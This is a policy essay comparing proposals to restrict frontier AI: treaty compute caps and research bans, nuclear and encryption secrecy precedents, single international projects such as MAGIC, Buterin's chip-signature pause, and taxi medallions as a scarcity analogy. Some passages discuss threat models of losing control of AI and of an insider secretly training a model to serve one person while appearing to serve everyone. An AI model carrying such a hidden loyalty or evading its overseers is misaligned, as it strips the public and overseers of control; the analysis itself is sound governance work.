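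Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. (He helped write the treaty, and is not the Barnett who warned about an indefinite pause.)

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on the method, and predicted about twentyfold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a likely range of 2- to 50-fold,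 but describes the guess as one that might change from day to day.

The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023. Earlier work had put the total gain in training efficiency over those years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. In small models, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the larger figure seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

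| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | At most about 1.5-fold | 11 or more |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2-fold | 5.7 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI, expected | 20-fold | 1.5 |
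| MIRI, highest | 60-fold | 1.1 |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what people measure as better algorithms actually comes from using more computation. A cap on computation would then slow that progress too, and the research ban would matter less than MIRI thinks. But their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the treaty's lower threshold. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over a recent year in which training runs grew little, which suggests that much of the improvement came from better data.

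Some of the fast progress comes from copying existing models. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% as much computation. The treaty would leave today's models in use, so people could keep copying them into smaller ones without discovering anything new. This would spread existing abilities widely but do less to create new ones, and MIRI mostly fears models better than any that exist.

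In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) held the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed, and an intelligence explosion still happened in 49% of his simulations. That should worry anyone who wants to limit chips but not research. However, he did not model any shortage of computation for training and experiments. The treaty would create that shortage, so the chance of an explosion under it should be lower.

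Whether a halt needs a research ban therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. For a two-year halt at a threefold rate, governments could lower the ceiling ninefold, to about 10²³ FLOP, without restricting research. At a twentyfold rate, they would have to lower it 400-fold, into the range where the draft now requires no permission. A halt of several decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, seems to need a research ban at almost any rate in the table.

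### What the draft would forbid

Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, or "dramatically" reduce the computation it needs
- ways of training outside monitored sites or evading the thresholds
- better designs for AI chips
- better ways of manufacturing them

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

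The treaty's technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to sort restricted research into two classes. "Controlled" research could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to stop "prohibited" research and bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. The division could propose changes to the definitions and move research from one class to the other, subject to the same vetoes as the rest of the treaty.

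The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It was broader, covering any improvement in the capability or efficiency of the most advanced models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The director could also use emergency powers to change which research was restricted, so a lawful project could suddenly become illegal.

The November text is better on breadth but gives officials more to interpret. Nobody would call a new method that cuts the computation needed by 10% dramatic, but eleven such methods would together cut it more than threefold, which is a full year's progress by MIRI's own figure. Officials would have to either ban small improvements or accept the progress the ban is meant to prevent.

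The exemption for applications has a similar problem. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. An official reading a proposal for this work would probably have classed it as application research and let it through. To catch the next advance of this kind, the division would have to be suspicious of a lot of work that turned out to be harmless.

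The limits on chip research would also make computing power scarcer over time. If computation per dollar would otherwise improve 1.3-fold a year, computation would cost about fourteen times as much after a ten-year freeze as it would have without one. Nvidia, or whoever owned the best permitted design, would no longer face the threat of a better one. Competitors might still bring prices down by matching that design, if officials allowed them to catch up.

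### How inspectors would check

A country can hide a few researchers much more easily than a data centre. Article IX would have each government set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. The United States and China could interview researchers in other member countries, and the home government could observe. They could also track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors inside risky organisations. The earlier draft also included tracking these researchers' whereabouts.

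Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families, and their employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. In mid-sized training runs, inspectors would treat any method not on the whitelist as evidence of banned research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Watching a few hundred people is feasible, and governments could pay many of them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists. But if a student running small experiments could make the dangerous discovery, inspectors would have to watch the 70,000 conference attendees.

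In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) called checking the research ban one of the treaty's weak points and described his list of methods as "a kitchen sink approach". Peter Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse inspections, and that perhaps no government would open its classified programmes to prove that they contain no AI research. The scheme also assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, interviewing scientists is much less useful, and inspectors have to look at what existing models are doing.

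Researchers who accidentally discovered something forbidden would report it through a secure channel to their own government, which would pass it to the Research Controls division. This is sensible if the alternative is publication. But it would also give a small group of officials a collection of the most powerful unpublished ideas in AI, which their governments would have good reason to want to see.

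### Nuclear secrecy and the hydrogen bomb article

MIRI's main precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it stays secret until an official decides to release it, whereas ordinary classification requires an official to decide to restrict it. The officials in Andreessen's story presumably had this law in mind, although it covers weapons, nuclear fuel and reactors, not most of physics.

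The bill was fairly liberal at first, and many scientists supported it. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress changed the word "dissemination" to "control" in the title of the section on information. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 copies of an issue because it contained an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe.

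The law's only major test in court came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used unclassified sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine with about 40,000 readers, planned to publish his account. The magazine wanted to show that secrecy excluded citizens from the debate on nuclear weapons and did not stop the weapons from spreading. The government sued to block publication, arguing that even public facts could become secret when combined.

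Morland and his editors refused security clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could write. Without clearances, they could not attend the closed hearings in their own case, and their lawyers, who could attend, were not allowed to tell them what was said.

Judge Robert Warren (1979) sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need "a large, sophisticated industrial capability". But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on ideas that did not work. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had failed to take full account of how one fission can set off others, and that nobody noticed for about a year.

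Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". People who want to restrict AI reason in much the same way. The argument is hard to resist once a judge accepts that the catastrophe is possible, and it gives little guidance on how probable the catastrophe must be. Warren, however, applied it only to the technical parts of one article, after reading sworn statements from experts on both sides.

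The ban lasted about half a year. While the magazine appealed, other newspapers published the information and the government gave up, according to Middle Tennessee State University's page *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. *The Progressive* ran the article that November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the rule is still in force.

### Why the controls on cryptography failed

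Until the 1990s the United States also treated strong encryption as a munition. Exporting it required a licence, and posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal district judge held that computer source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, by two to one, that the export licensing rules for encryption were an unlawful restraint on publication. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they had done so, the government let companies export most consumer encryption after a single review and let people post source code online if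 they notified officials. As Scher points out, the case is therefore a weaker precedent than people often assume.

The government had reasons to relax its export rules besides the lawsuit. For years, American companies could freely export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke such a key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. Foreign companies sold stronger products, and American software firms complained that they were losing customers. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, printed its code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

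Neither government nor courts kept the hydrogen bomb article secret in the end, so better secrecy does not explain why one control lasted and the other failed. The important difference is what a person needs besides the knowledge:

| | Hydrogen bombs | Strong encryption | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What else a user needs | Nuclear material and heavy industry | An ordinary computer | Many specialised chips, but fewer each year |
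| Who wants it | A few governments | Banks, shops, almost everybody online | Almost every business and government |
| Who develops it | Mostly government laboratories | Universities and companies in many countries | Companies and universities in many countries |

Five countries had the hydrogen bomb when Warren ruled, and few have joined them since, although anyone can now read Morland's article. Governments control uranium and plutonium, so a leak about weapon design does limited damage. Encryption had no such second barrier, so control failed completely once the code was public.

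Advanced AI still has that second barrier, because an algorithm is of little use for building a frontier model without a large data centre. As long as the chip limits work, a research ban can leak without causing a disaster. But each leak reduces the number of chips needed to build such a model, which makes AI more like encryption. Commercial demand for AI is also already far larger than demand for encryption was in the 1990s. However, only the United States and its closest partners strictly enforced the rules on encryption, and a treaty that China also enforced would leave less room for foreign competition.

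In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed to avoid certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The US government turned their agreement into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as the work proved safer than people had feared. AI would be harder to handle this way. Biologists could learn about the risk from small, contained experiments, but MIRI doubts that anyone can test a superintelligence safely.

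### What secrecy and funding limits have cost

The economist Daniel Gross measured the effects of secrecy orders on American patent applications during the Second World War. Officials issued about 11,000, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the patent office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or seeking a patent abroad. The government cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could compare fields with many orders to fields with few, before, during and after the policy.

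He found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, as officials intended. They also held back commercial use of the inventions and discouraged later inventions that built on them. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended. Some of this shift may reflect companies keeping inventions secret rather than abandoning them, since patents don't record unpublished work.

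The lasting effect matters most for AI. MIRI would like companies to move from general-purpose AI to specific applications, and Gross's results suggest that they would and that the move might outlast the ban. However, the wartime government often bought the secret inventions and kept using them, whereas the treaty is supposed to stop everyone from using prohibited research. The treaty would also ban work before anyone had done it, so the loss would probably be larger than in Gross's study, and harder to measure because nobody would know what the researchers would have found.

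After the war, Congress made the system of secrecy orders permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and about 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Agencies have to renew most of them each year, but this is evidently not much of an obstacle when officials decide in private and the inventor cannot discuss the invention publicly.

President George W. Bush imposed a milder limit in August 2001, when he restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. To measure the policy's effect, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), counted later papers that cited the field's founding articles. They compared American scientists with foreign ones, and stem cells with fields the policy did not affect.

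American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came mainly from elite American universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners, while scientists with less money and fewer connections did worse.

Companies pay for most advanced AI research, so a similar limit on federal grants would hardly affect the frontier. It would mainly hurt universities, which already struggle to afford computing power. A legal ban in one country would apply to the companies, but the stem-cell results suggest that some of the work would continue with foreign partners. MIRI's worldwide ban is meant to prevent that, and nobody has measured the losses from anything like it. A ban would probably stop more research than the 35 to 40% figure suggests, because the stem-cell policy made nothing illegal.

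### Free speech and the loss of safety research

In the United States, a general ban on publishing or teaching AI research would probably fail in court. Scher himself calls banning research by default "an unconstitutional thing to do", although he thinks the nuclear and encryption cases leave some room for narrower bans. A treaty would not avoid this problem, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that the government cannot use an international agreement to escape the Bill of Rights.

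Limits on computation are much easier to defend than bans on research, since running 100,000 chips is an activity that the government can regulate like any other industry, while a paper describing a training method is speech. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with restrictions on the funding and publication of research, and expect most researchers to obey the law. Restricting funding is safer than restricting publication, but most of the money is private, so Congress would have to forbid companies from paying for the work. Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Researchers, including graduate students, would then have much more reason to worry about what "significantly" means in the draft.

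The ban could also stop some research that makes AI safer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgments of its behaviour, partly because they wanted AI to do what people intend. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Officials could reasonably have classed the work as safety research in 2017, but today they could just as reasonably class it as an improvement to general-purpose AI.

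MIRI's draft would let people study existing models and train small ones, which leaves room for a good deal of safety work. But a new safety method that changes how a mid-sized model learns would not be on the approved list. Its inventor would need permission from a body whose main job is to prevent new training methods. MIRI wants years of success in alignment research before anyone lifts the ceiling, so if that body is strict, it could prolong the ban by blocking that research.

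Secrecy about research also limits public debate. After a Soviet nuclear test in August 1953, newspapers announced that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb. American scientists who knew it was a cruder device could not tell the public. The Atomic Energy Commission had earlier considered its own hydrogen bomb work too secret to share with the military committee that was supposed to advise it. An AI research ban would similarly make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the danger still justified the ban, because the best evidence might be in papers that nobody could publish.

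MIRI responds to most of these objections that the ban would be narrow, and that the harm from wrongly allowing dangerous research could not be undone. The second point repeats Warren's argument, and its strength depends on the probability of catastrophe. As for the first, it is hard to believe that the ban would stay narrow for several decades. A narrow ban would miss the next translation paper that turned out to matter, and each such failure would be a good argument for widening it.

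### The complaint that open research makes limits useless

Other supporters of strict limits think Plan A fails because it would make companies publish whatever research it did not ban. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects people who experiment with small models and share their findings to discover how to build superintelligence. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups might then be able to build it, and restrictions on giant data centres would not stop them. People who share this view want criminal penalties for spreading the most important discoveries, modelled on nuclear secrecy laws.

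The results from Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this. In their reconstruction, two inventions accounted for 88% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, and these helped mainly in large training runs. But the results cover inventions from the past decade, and Byrnes expects something unlike them. Existing data cannot settle the disagreement.

Plan A would try to steer companies toward improvements that need a lot of computation or are too bulky to copy easily. It would also make companies publish their discoveries, which weakens the incentive to race because they could not keep the profit from them. The AI Futures Project accepts that publishing an efficient new method would also give it to any secret project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has said he is open to restricting what researchers may tell each other if there is enough political support, but he worries that such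 restrictions would make the public worse at judging AI's risks.

Under a secrecy regime, American and Chinese inspectors would sit in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of any very efficient method while everyone else would not. Each could then run it in secret on a modest number of chips, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't doing so. The arrangement would hold only if both governments feared the technology enough to leave it unused even when each expected the other to cheat.

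## A ban for everyone except one official project

Two governments that suspect each other of secretly using a banned method could do the dangerous research together. Several plans would let a single public laboratory do research that is banned for everyone else. That laboratory would have the most capable AI in the world and, in some versions, would also decide what everyone else may build.

### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

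*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that Andrea Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, another AI policy researcher. Member countries would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP for armies as well as companies, and MIRI later chose the same ceiling. They would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it took. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits and formal risk assessments. The lower threshold would affect graduate students, because a single H100 chip at 30% efficiency performs 10²¹ operations in 39 days, which would cost about $2,200 at the rental price of March 2026.

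The draft is stricter than MIRI's about existing models because it bans possessing or using a system above the ceiling, as well as training one. GPT-4 was already twenty times over that ceiling. Because of the ban on use, nobody could collect a scarcity rent on an old model, which removes the grandfathering problem in MIRI's draft. But a government that signed today would have to make people delete open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 from their own machines, and it could hardly check that they had without searching those machines.

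The treaty would take effect once two countries had ratified it. Members would review the ceiling at least once a year and could leave with six months' notice. They would negotiate to create an agency that would enforce the treaty, adjust the thresholds and study how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The text doesn't exempt the agency from the ban, but the agency could hardly get that evidence without building something above the ceiling.

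### The consortium that could exceed the cap

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) explicitly proposes that only a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, be allowed to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes the consortium as a single guarded facility in a neutral place such as Singapore, or possibly a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

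The MAGIC proposal suggests that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the consortium. Membership would be open to every country, but the proposal includes no voting rule. All members would enforce the ban at home, while only selected scientists would work on the most advanced research. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with member countries. The first benefits would be scientific, such as new medicines, and could be shared at almost no cost. Later, members would share the profits from general-purpose AI "equitably", but no formula exists for doing so. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips.

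*Taking control* also proposes that MAGIC set the thresholds, certify the national regulators that supervise everyone else, and maintain a "kill switch" for stopping other developers in an emergency. The strongest AI developer would write the rules for all the others. Similarly, in many European countries the post office once ran the telephone network and decided who else could sell equipment for it. The European Community made these countries separate the two jobs around 1990.

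The conflict of interest could be large. Suppose a customer values the best lawful private model at $100 a month, and competition holds its price to its running cost of $20. If the customer values MAGIC's model at $500 and it also costs $20 to run, MAGIC can charge up to $420 before the customer prefers the private one, which gives it a scarcity rent of up to $400 per customer per month. The member governments would share this rent and lose some of it whenever they raised the ceiling for private developers.

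### A Narrow Path

In 2024 ControlAI, the advocacy group Miotti founded, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in which the ban comes well before the project. In the first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing, including a joint laboratory called GUARD. People would develop "transformative AI under human control" only in the third phase, using a science of intelligence that does not yet exist.

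The first phase would also stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. The ban would cover only "found systems", which a computer produces by mathematical optimisation instead of a person writing the code, so that ordinary software is spared. On LessWrong, a reader of *A Narrow Path* pointed out that this seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI. Another suggested that GUARD could sell stock and subscriptions, which would win over the industry but would also give investors a reason to keep everybody else under the ceiling.

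ControlAI has since focused its public case on the ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### What a single project would gain

Supporters mainly want to end the race. A company that stops to investigate a warning sign may lose its lead, but MAGIC would have no lawful competitors. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them until it could show they were safe, and only then try to make them more capable. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

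A single official project could also be harder to steal from than several companies. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into groups that each know only their own part of the work, and threaten leakers with prison. Scientists who left could not work on similar AI elsewhere. Their precedent is the Manhattan Project, which they say kept its nature secret while employing about 130,000 people. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

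Miotti presents MAGIC as democratic oversight of decisions that a few companies now make alone. Governments would have more say than they do over a private laboratory, but their citizens might not. Some of those governments are not elected, and the secrecy that protects the models would also stop journalists and outside scientists from checking the project's claims about them. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single project.

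### Does it matter who builds it?

Some safety advocates object that the exemption contradicts the reason for the cap. If nobody knows how to control a system above the ceiling, an international laboratory doesn't know either, and security against intruders doesn't protect against an AI already inside the laboratory. If a careful laboratory can safely exceed the ceiling, armies and companies will ask why they can't do the same for their own urgent projects. A ban without exceptions is also easier to explain to the public. MIRI's draft doesn't allow any official laboratory to exceed its ceiling, although Scher and colleagues would want a cautious project under global monitoring before anyone lifted the ceiling.

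The objection is right that an official project could build a system as dangerous as anyone else's, but allowing only one project reduces the number of attempts that could go wrong. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With one project it is 5%, and with a ban that everybody obeys it is close to zero. Real developers use similar methods and would make similar mistakes, so the gain from having only one is smaller than this. But a project without competitors could also be more careful, which would lower its own risk below 5%.

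It would be hard to call MAGIC's first years reckless, because companies have already sold models far more capable than GPT-4 without humans losing control of the world. The contradiction would become serious when MAGIC tried to build a model more capable than any existing one. Its own researchers, who would have spent years preparing to build that model, would then supply much of the evidence that building it was safe.

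### Power in one place

Other critics worry more about who owns the AI than about the AI itself. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a smaller merger, in which Western countries combine their efforts while China continues separately. It concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that the merger would probably do more harm than good.

Its doubts about racing and security mostly concern competition with China. China might respond by centralising its own work and trying harder to steal the Western models. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be hard to pause at the crucial moment. MAGIC would avoid much of this if China joined.

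The argument about power gets stronger if China joins, because no rival project would remain anywhere. When several companies have similar models, each has the expertise to notice that another is misbehaving and a commercial reason to say so. They also compete to sell their best models to the rest of the world, while a monopoly can keep its best model to itself. Forethought argues that such a monopoly makes a coup easier. Someone inside could secretly train the AI to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody, and few outsiders would be able to detect it. A plotter normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work. Such a coup could lead to the permanent tyranny that critics of MIRI's treaty fear.

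A single project could have checks on its power, such as a rule that lets many companies sell access to its models. Forethought notes that such checks are only policy, so they are easier to reverse than competition. Competitors restrain a company whether or not it agrees. Forethought had seen no plan with checks that looked nearly strong enough.

A public project does not have to come with a ban. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) want countries other than the United States and China to pool their chips, scientists and data to compete with the leaders, as Airbus did with Boeing. They expect the largest computing cluster to cost about $21 billion by 2028, which few of these countries could afford alone. Their project would reduce the existing companies' rents by adding a developer without removing the others. It would not slow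 the race, and might speed it up.

### An American majority

Forethought has also published the most detailed plan for governing an exempt project, *An international project to develop AGI* by the philosopher William MacAskill. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Miotti's ceiling. They would also have to accept checks that the new model could not do much AI research by itself.

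Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them, so all the founders together would have 67%, just enough to make a major decision.

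Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23% on offer, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could also make major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but his draft treaty text omits that requirement.

Countries that stayed out but broke no rules would share in the profits. The plan splits 5% of the shares equally among all countries and another 5% in proportion to population. India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the shares without investing anything. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade in AI.

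MacAskill says the United States might accept the plan because it could "entrench its dominance in AI by creating a monopoly" that it largely controls. Two physical safeguards would limit that control. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model, so none could run it alone. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse to share the shutdown switches.

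The arrangement would be temporary, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An end date matters more here than for most limits, because Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. MacAskill tentatively favours the plan, but says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also proposes a narrower monopoly, which would mainly restrict AI's ability to do AI research and leave others free to develop uses such as forecasting.

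### Safeguards inside a government project

The United States could create a near-monopoly without a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act might let the President direct so many chips to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She takes no position on whether this would be wise, but lists ways to make it less dangerous.

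The most important is a board of technical experts that Congress would legally empower to refuse a new training run or wider permissions for an AI system. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case without naming them. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

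These measures are better suited to preventing accidents than a seizure of power. Warnings would go to the board and to executive branch officials, but a president who wanted to misuse the project would be in charge of those officials. Most of the safeguards also rely on human employees who can see what is happening and object. As AI took over more of the research, there would be fewer such people, and they would understand less of it. Hastings-Woodhouse partly anticipates this by having the board limit the authority of AIs doing research and by asking for a plan against internal power grabs. But it would be safer to set those limits before the project had anything worth seizing.

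### Buterin's pause with no exceptions

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that governments exempt them from safety rules by default. He would rely first on making people pay for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

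Each new industrial AI chip would contain a part that shut it down unless it received three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep one army's data centre running while shutting down the others. Laptops would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of a weekly check-in to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

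| Design | Who may exceed the limit | What officials decide | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Nobody that the text names | Where the thresholds lie | When the agency is satisfied that it can build superintelligence safely |
| MAGIC | MAGIC | The thresholds, who sees the research, what to build and when | When its researchers and world leaders are satisfied |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, and members it approves | Who builds the AI, its values, its release, which countries are in good standing | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
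| Buterin's pause | Nobody with a locked chip | Whether to sign each week | When all three bodies sign again, ideally within two years |

Buterin's proposal leaves officials the fewest choices, since they decide only whether to sign. But because all three signatures are necessary, any one body could stop every locked chip in the world, or threaten to. If each body had a 5% chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 14% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to 0.7%, but a real emergency pause would then need two bodies to agree.

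A shutdown would also be extremely expensive. On the demand curve used earlier, a 90% cut would leave 8 of 80 units of computing, raise the price from 20 to 92, and destroy 81% of the value buyers get from computing. Nobody would impose that loss to protect a favoured company's profits, and this counts in support of the design.

The rent would go to whoever still had working chips. Chips made before the scheme began would have no lock, and if the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, their share would take more than three years to fall to a tenth. Until then, the bodies could not cut computing power by even 90%, and an army with a warehouse of old chips would have the exemption Buterin wanted to prevent. A government with its own chip factories could also make new chips without the lock, which Buterin would counter with random inspections. He calls the idea a stopgap because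 he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will be able to do about five years later.

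## Taxi medallions and hospital certificates of need

No AI limit has lasted long enough for us to see what people do once they have borrowed money and planned retirements around it. But New York City has limited its taxis since 1937, and in the 1960s and 1970s most American states began requiring hospitals to get permission to expand.

### The price of a New York taxi permit

In the 1930s unlicensed cabs crowded New York's streets. The city made it illegal to run a taxi without a medallion, a tin plate bolted to the hood, and sold the medallions for $10 each. The DC Office of the Chief Financial Officer counts 13,566 medallions in 1937 and 11,787 from the 1940s to 1996. Owners could resell their medallions, although the city eventually required about half to belong to the person driving the cab.

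A historian cited by City Limits wrote that nobody expected a medallion to be worth more than its $10 fee. By 1950 the average price was $5,000. Brian Rosenthal reported in a 2019 New York Times investigation (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times*) that prices reached $100,000 in 1985, $200,000 in 1997 and more than $1 million in 2014.

A medallion is worth money only because the city has fewer taxis than it would without the limit, so its price reflects the scarcity rent buyers expect it to bring in. Suppose a cab takes in $100,000 a year, and the car, the fuel and a normal wage for the driver cost $70,000. The rent is the remaining $30,000. To a buyer who could earn 5% elsewhere, $30,000 a year forever is worth 30,000 ÷ 0.05 = $600,000. If the buyer expects the rent to grow by 2% a year, the medallion is worth 30,000 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02) = $1 million. If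 the buyer expects a steady $30,000 but thinks the city will lift the limit in ten years, the medallion is worth only about $230,000, so the price depends heavily on how long people think the limit will last.

By 2014 the real price had risen well above any sensible estimate of the rent. It had gone up fivefold since 2002, while drivers' incomes had barely changed. Rosenthal found that lenders had stopped asking for down payments and were making interest-only loans to drivers. One fleet owner said he overpaid at city auctions to raise the value of the medallions he already had. At the peak, buyers typically earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to their lenders, which made sense only if they could later sell or refinance at a higher price.

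The city helped push the price up. It held 16 medallion auctions between 2004 and 2014 and advertised them as a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity". Under two mayors it made more than $855 million from the sales and from taxes on private resales. A city analyst warned in 2010 that drivers could not afford their loans, and his superiors ignored him. The desire for revenue gave officials a reason to keep buyers optimistic, though it also loosened the limit a little, since the city now has 1,800 more medallions than in 1996, an increase of 15%.

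### The collapse

The city never abolished the medallion, but in 2011 Uber arrived with cars that passengers ordered by phone, under a different licence that the city had not capped. Taxi rides in New York fell from 13 million in January 2013 to 6.7 million in January 2019, according to Brooklyn Eagle (2025). The price of a medallion fell to around $600,000 by 2016 and eventually to 90% below its peak.

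Revenue per yellow cab had fallen by only about 10%, but a small fall in revenue can cause a much larger fall in the price of a medallion. In the example, a 10% fall in revenue with unchanged costs cuts the rent from $30,000 to $20,000. If buyers also expect the rent to shrink by 15% a year, the medallion is worth 20,000 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15) = $100,000, a tenth of its former price. Lenders blamed Uber for the collapse, while nearly all the industry veterans Rosenthal interviewed said that the bad loans would have caused one anyway. Both explanations are probably right, since the loans made the price vulnerable to a shock and Uber ended the belief that the scarcity would last.

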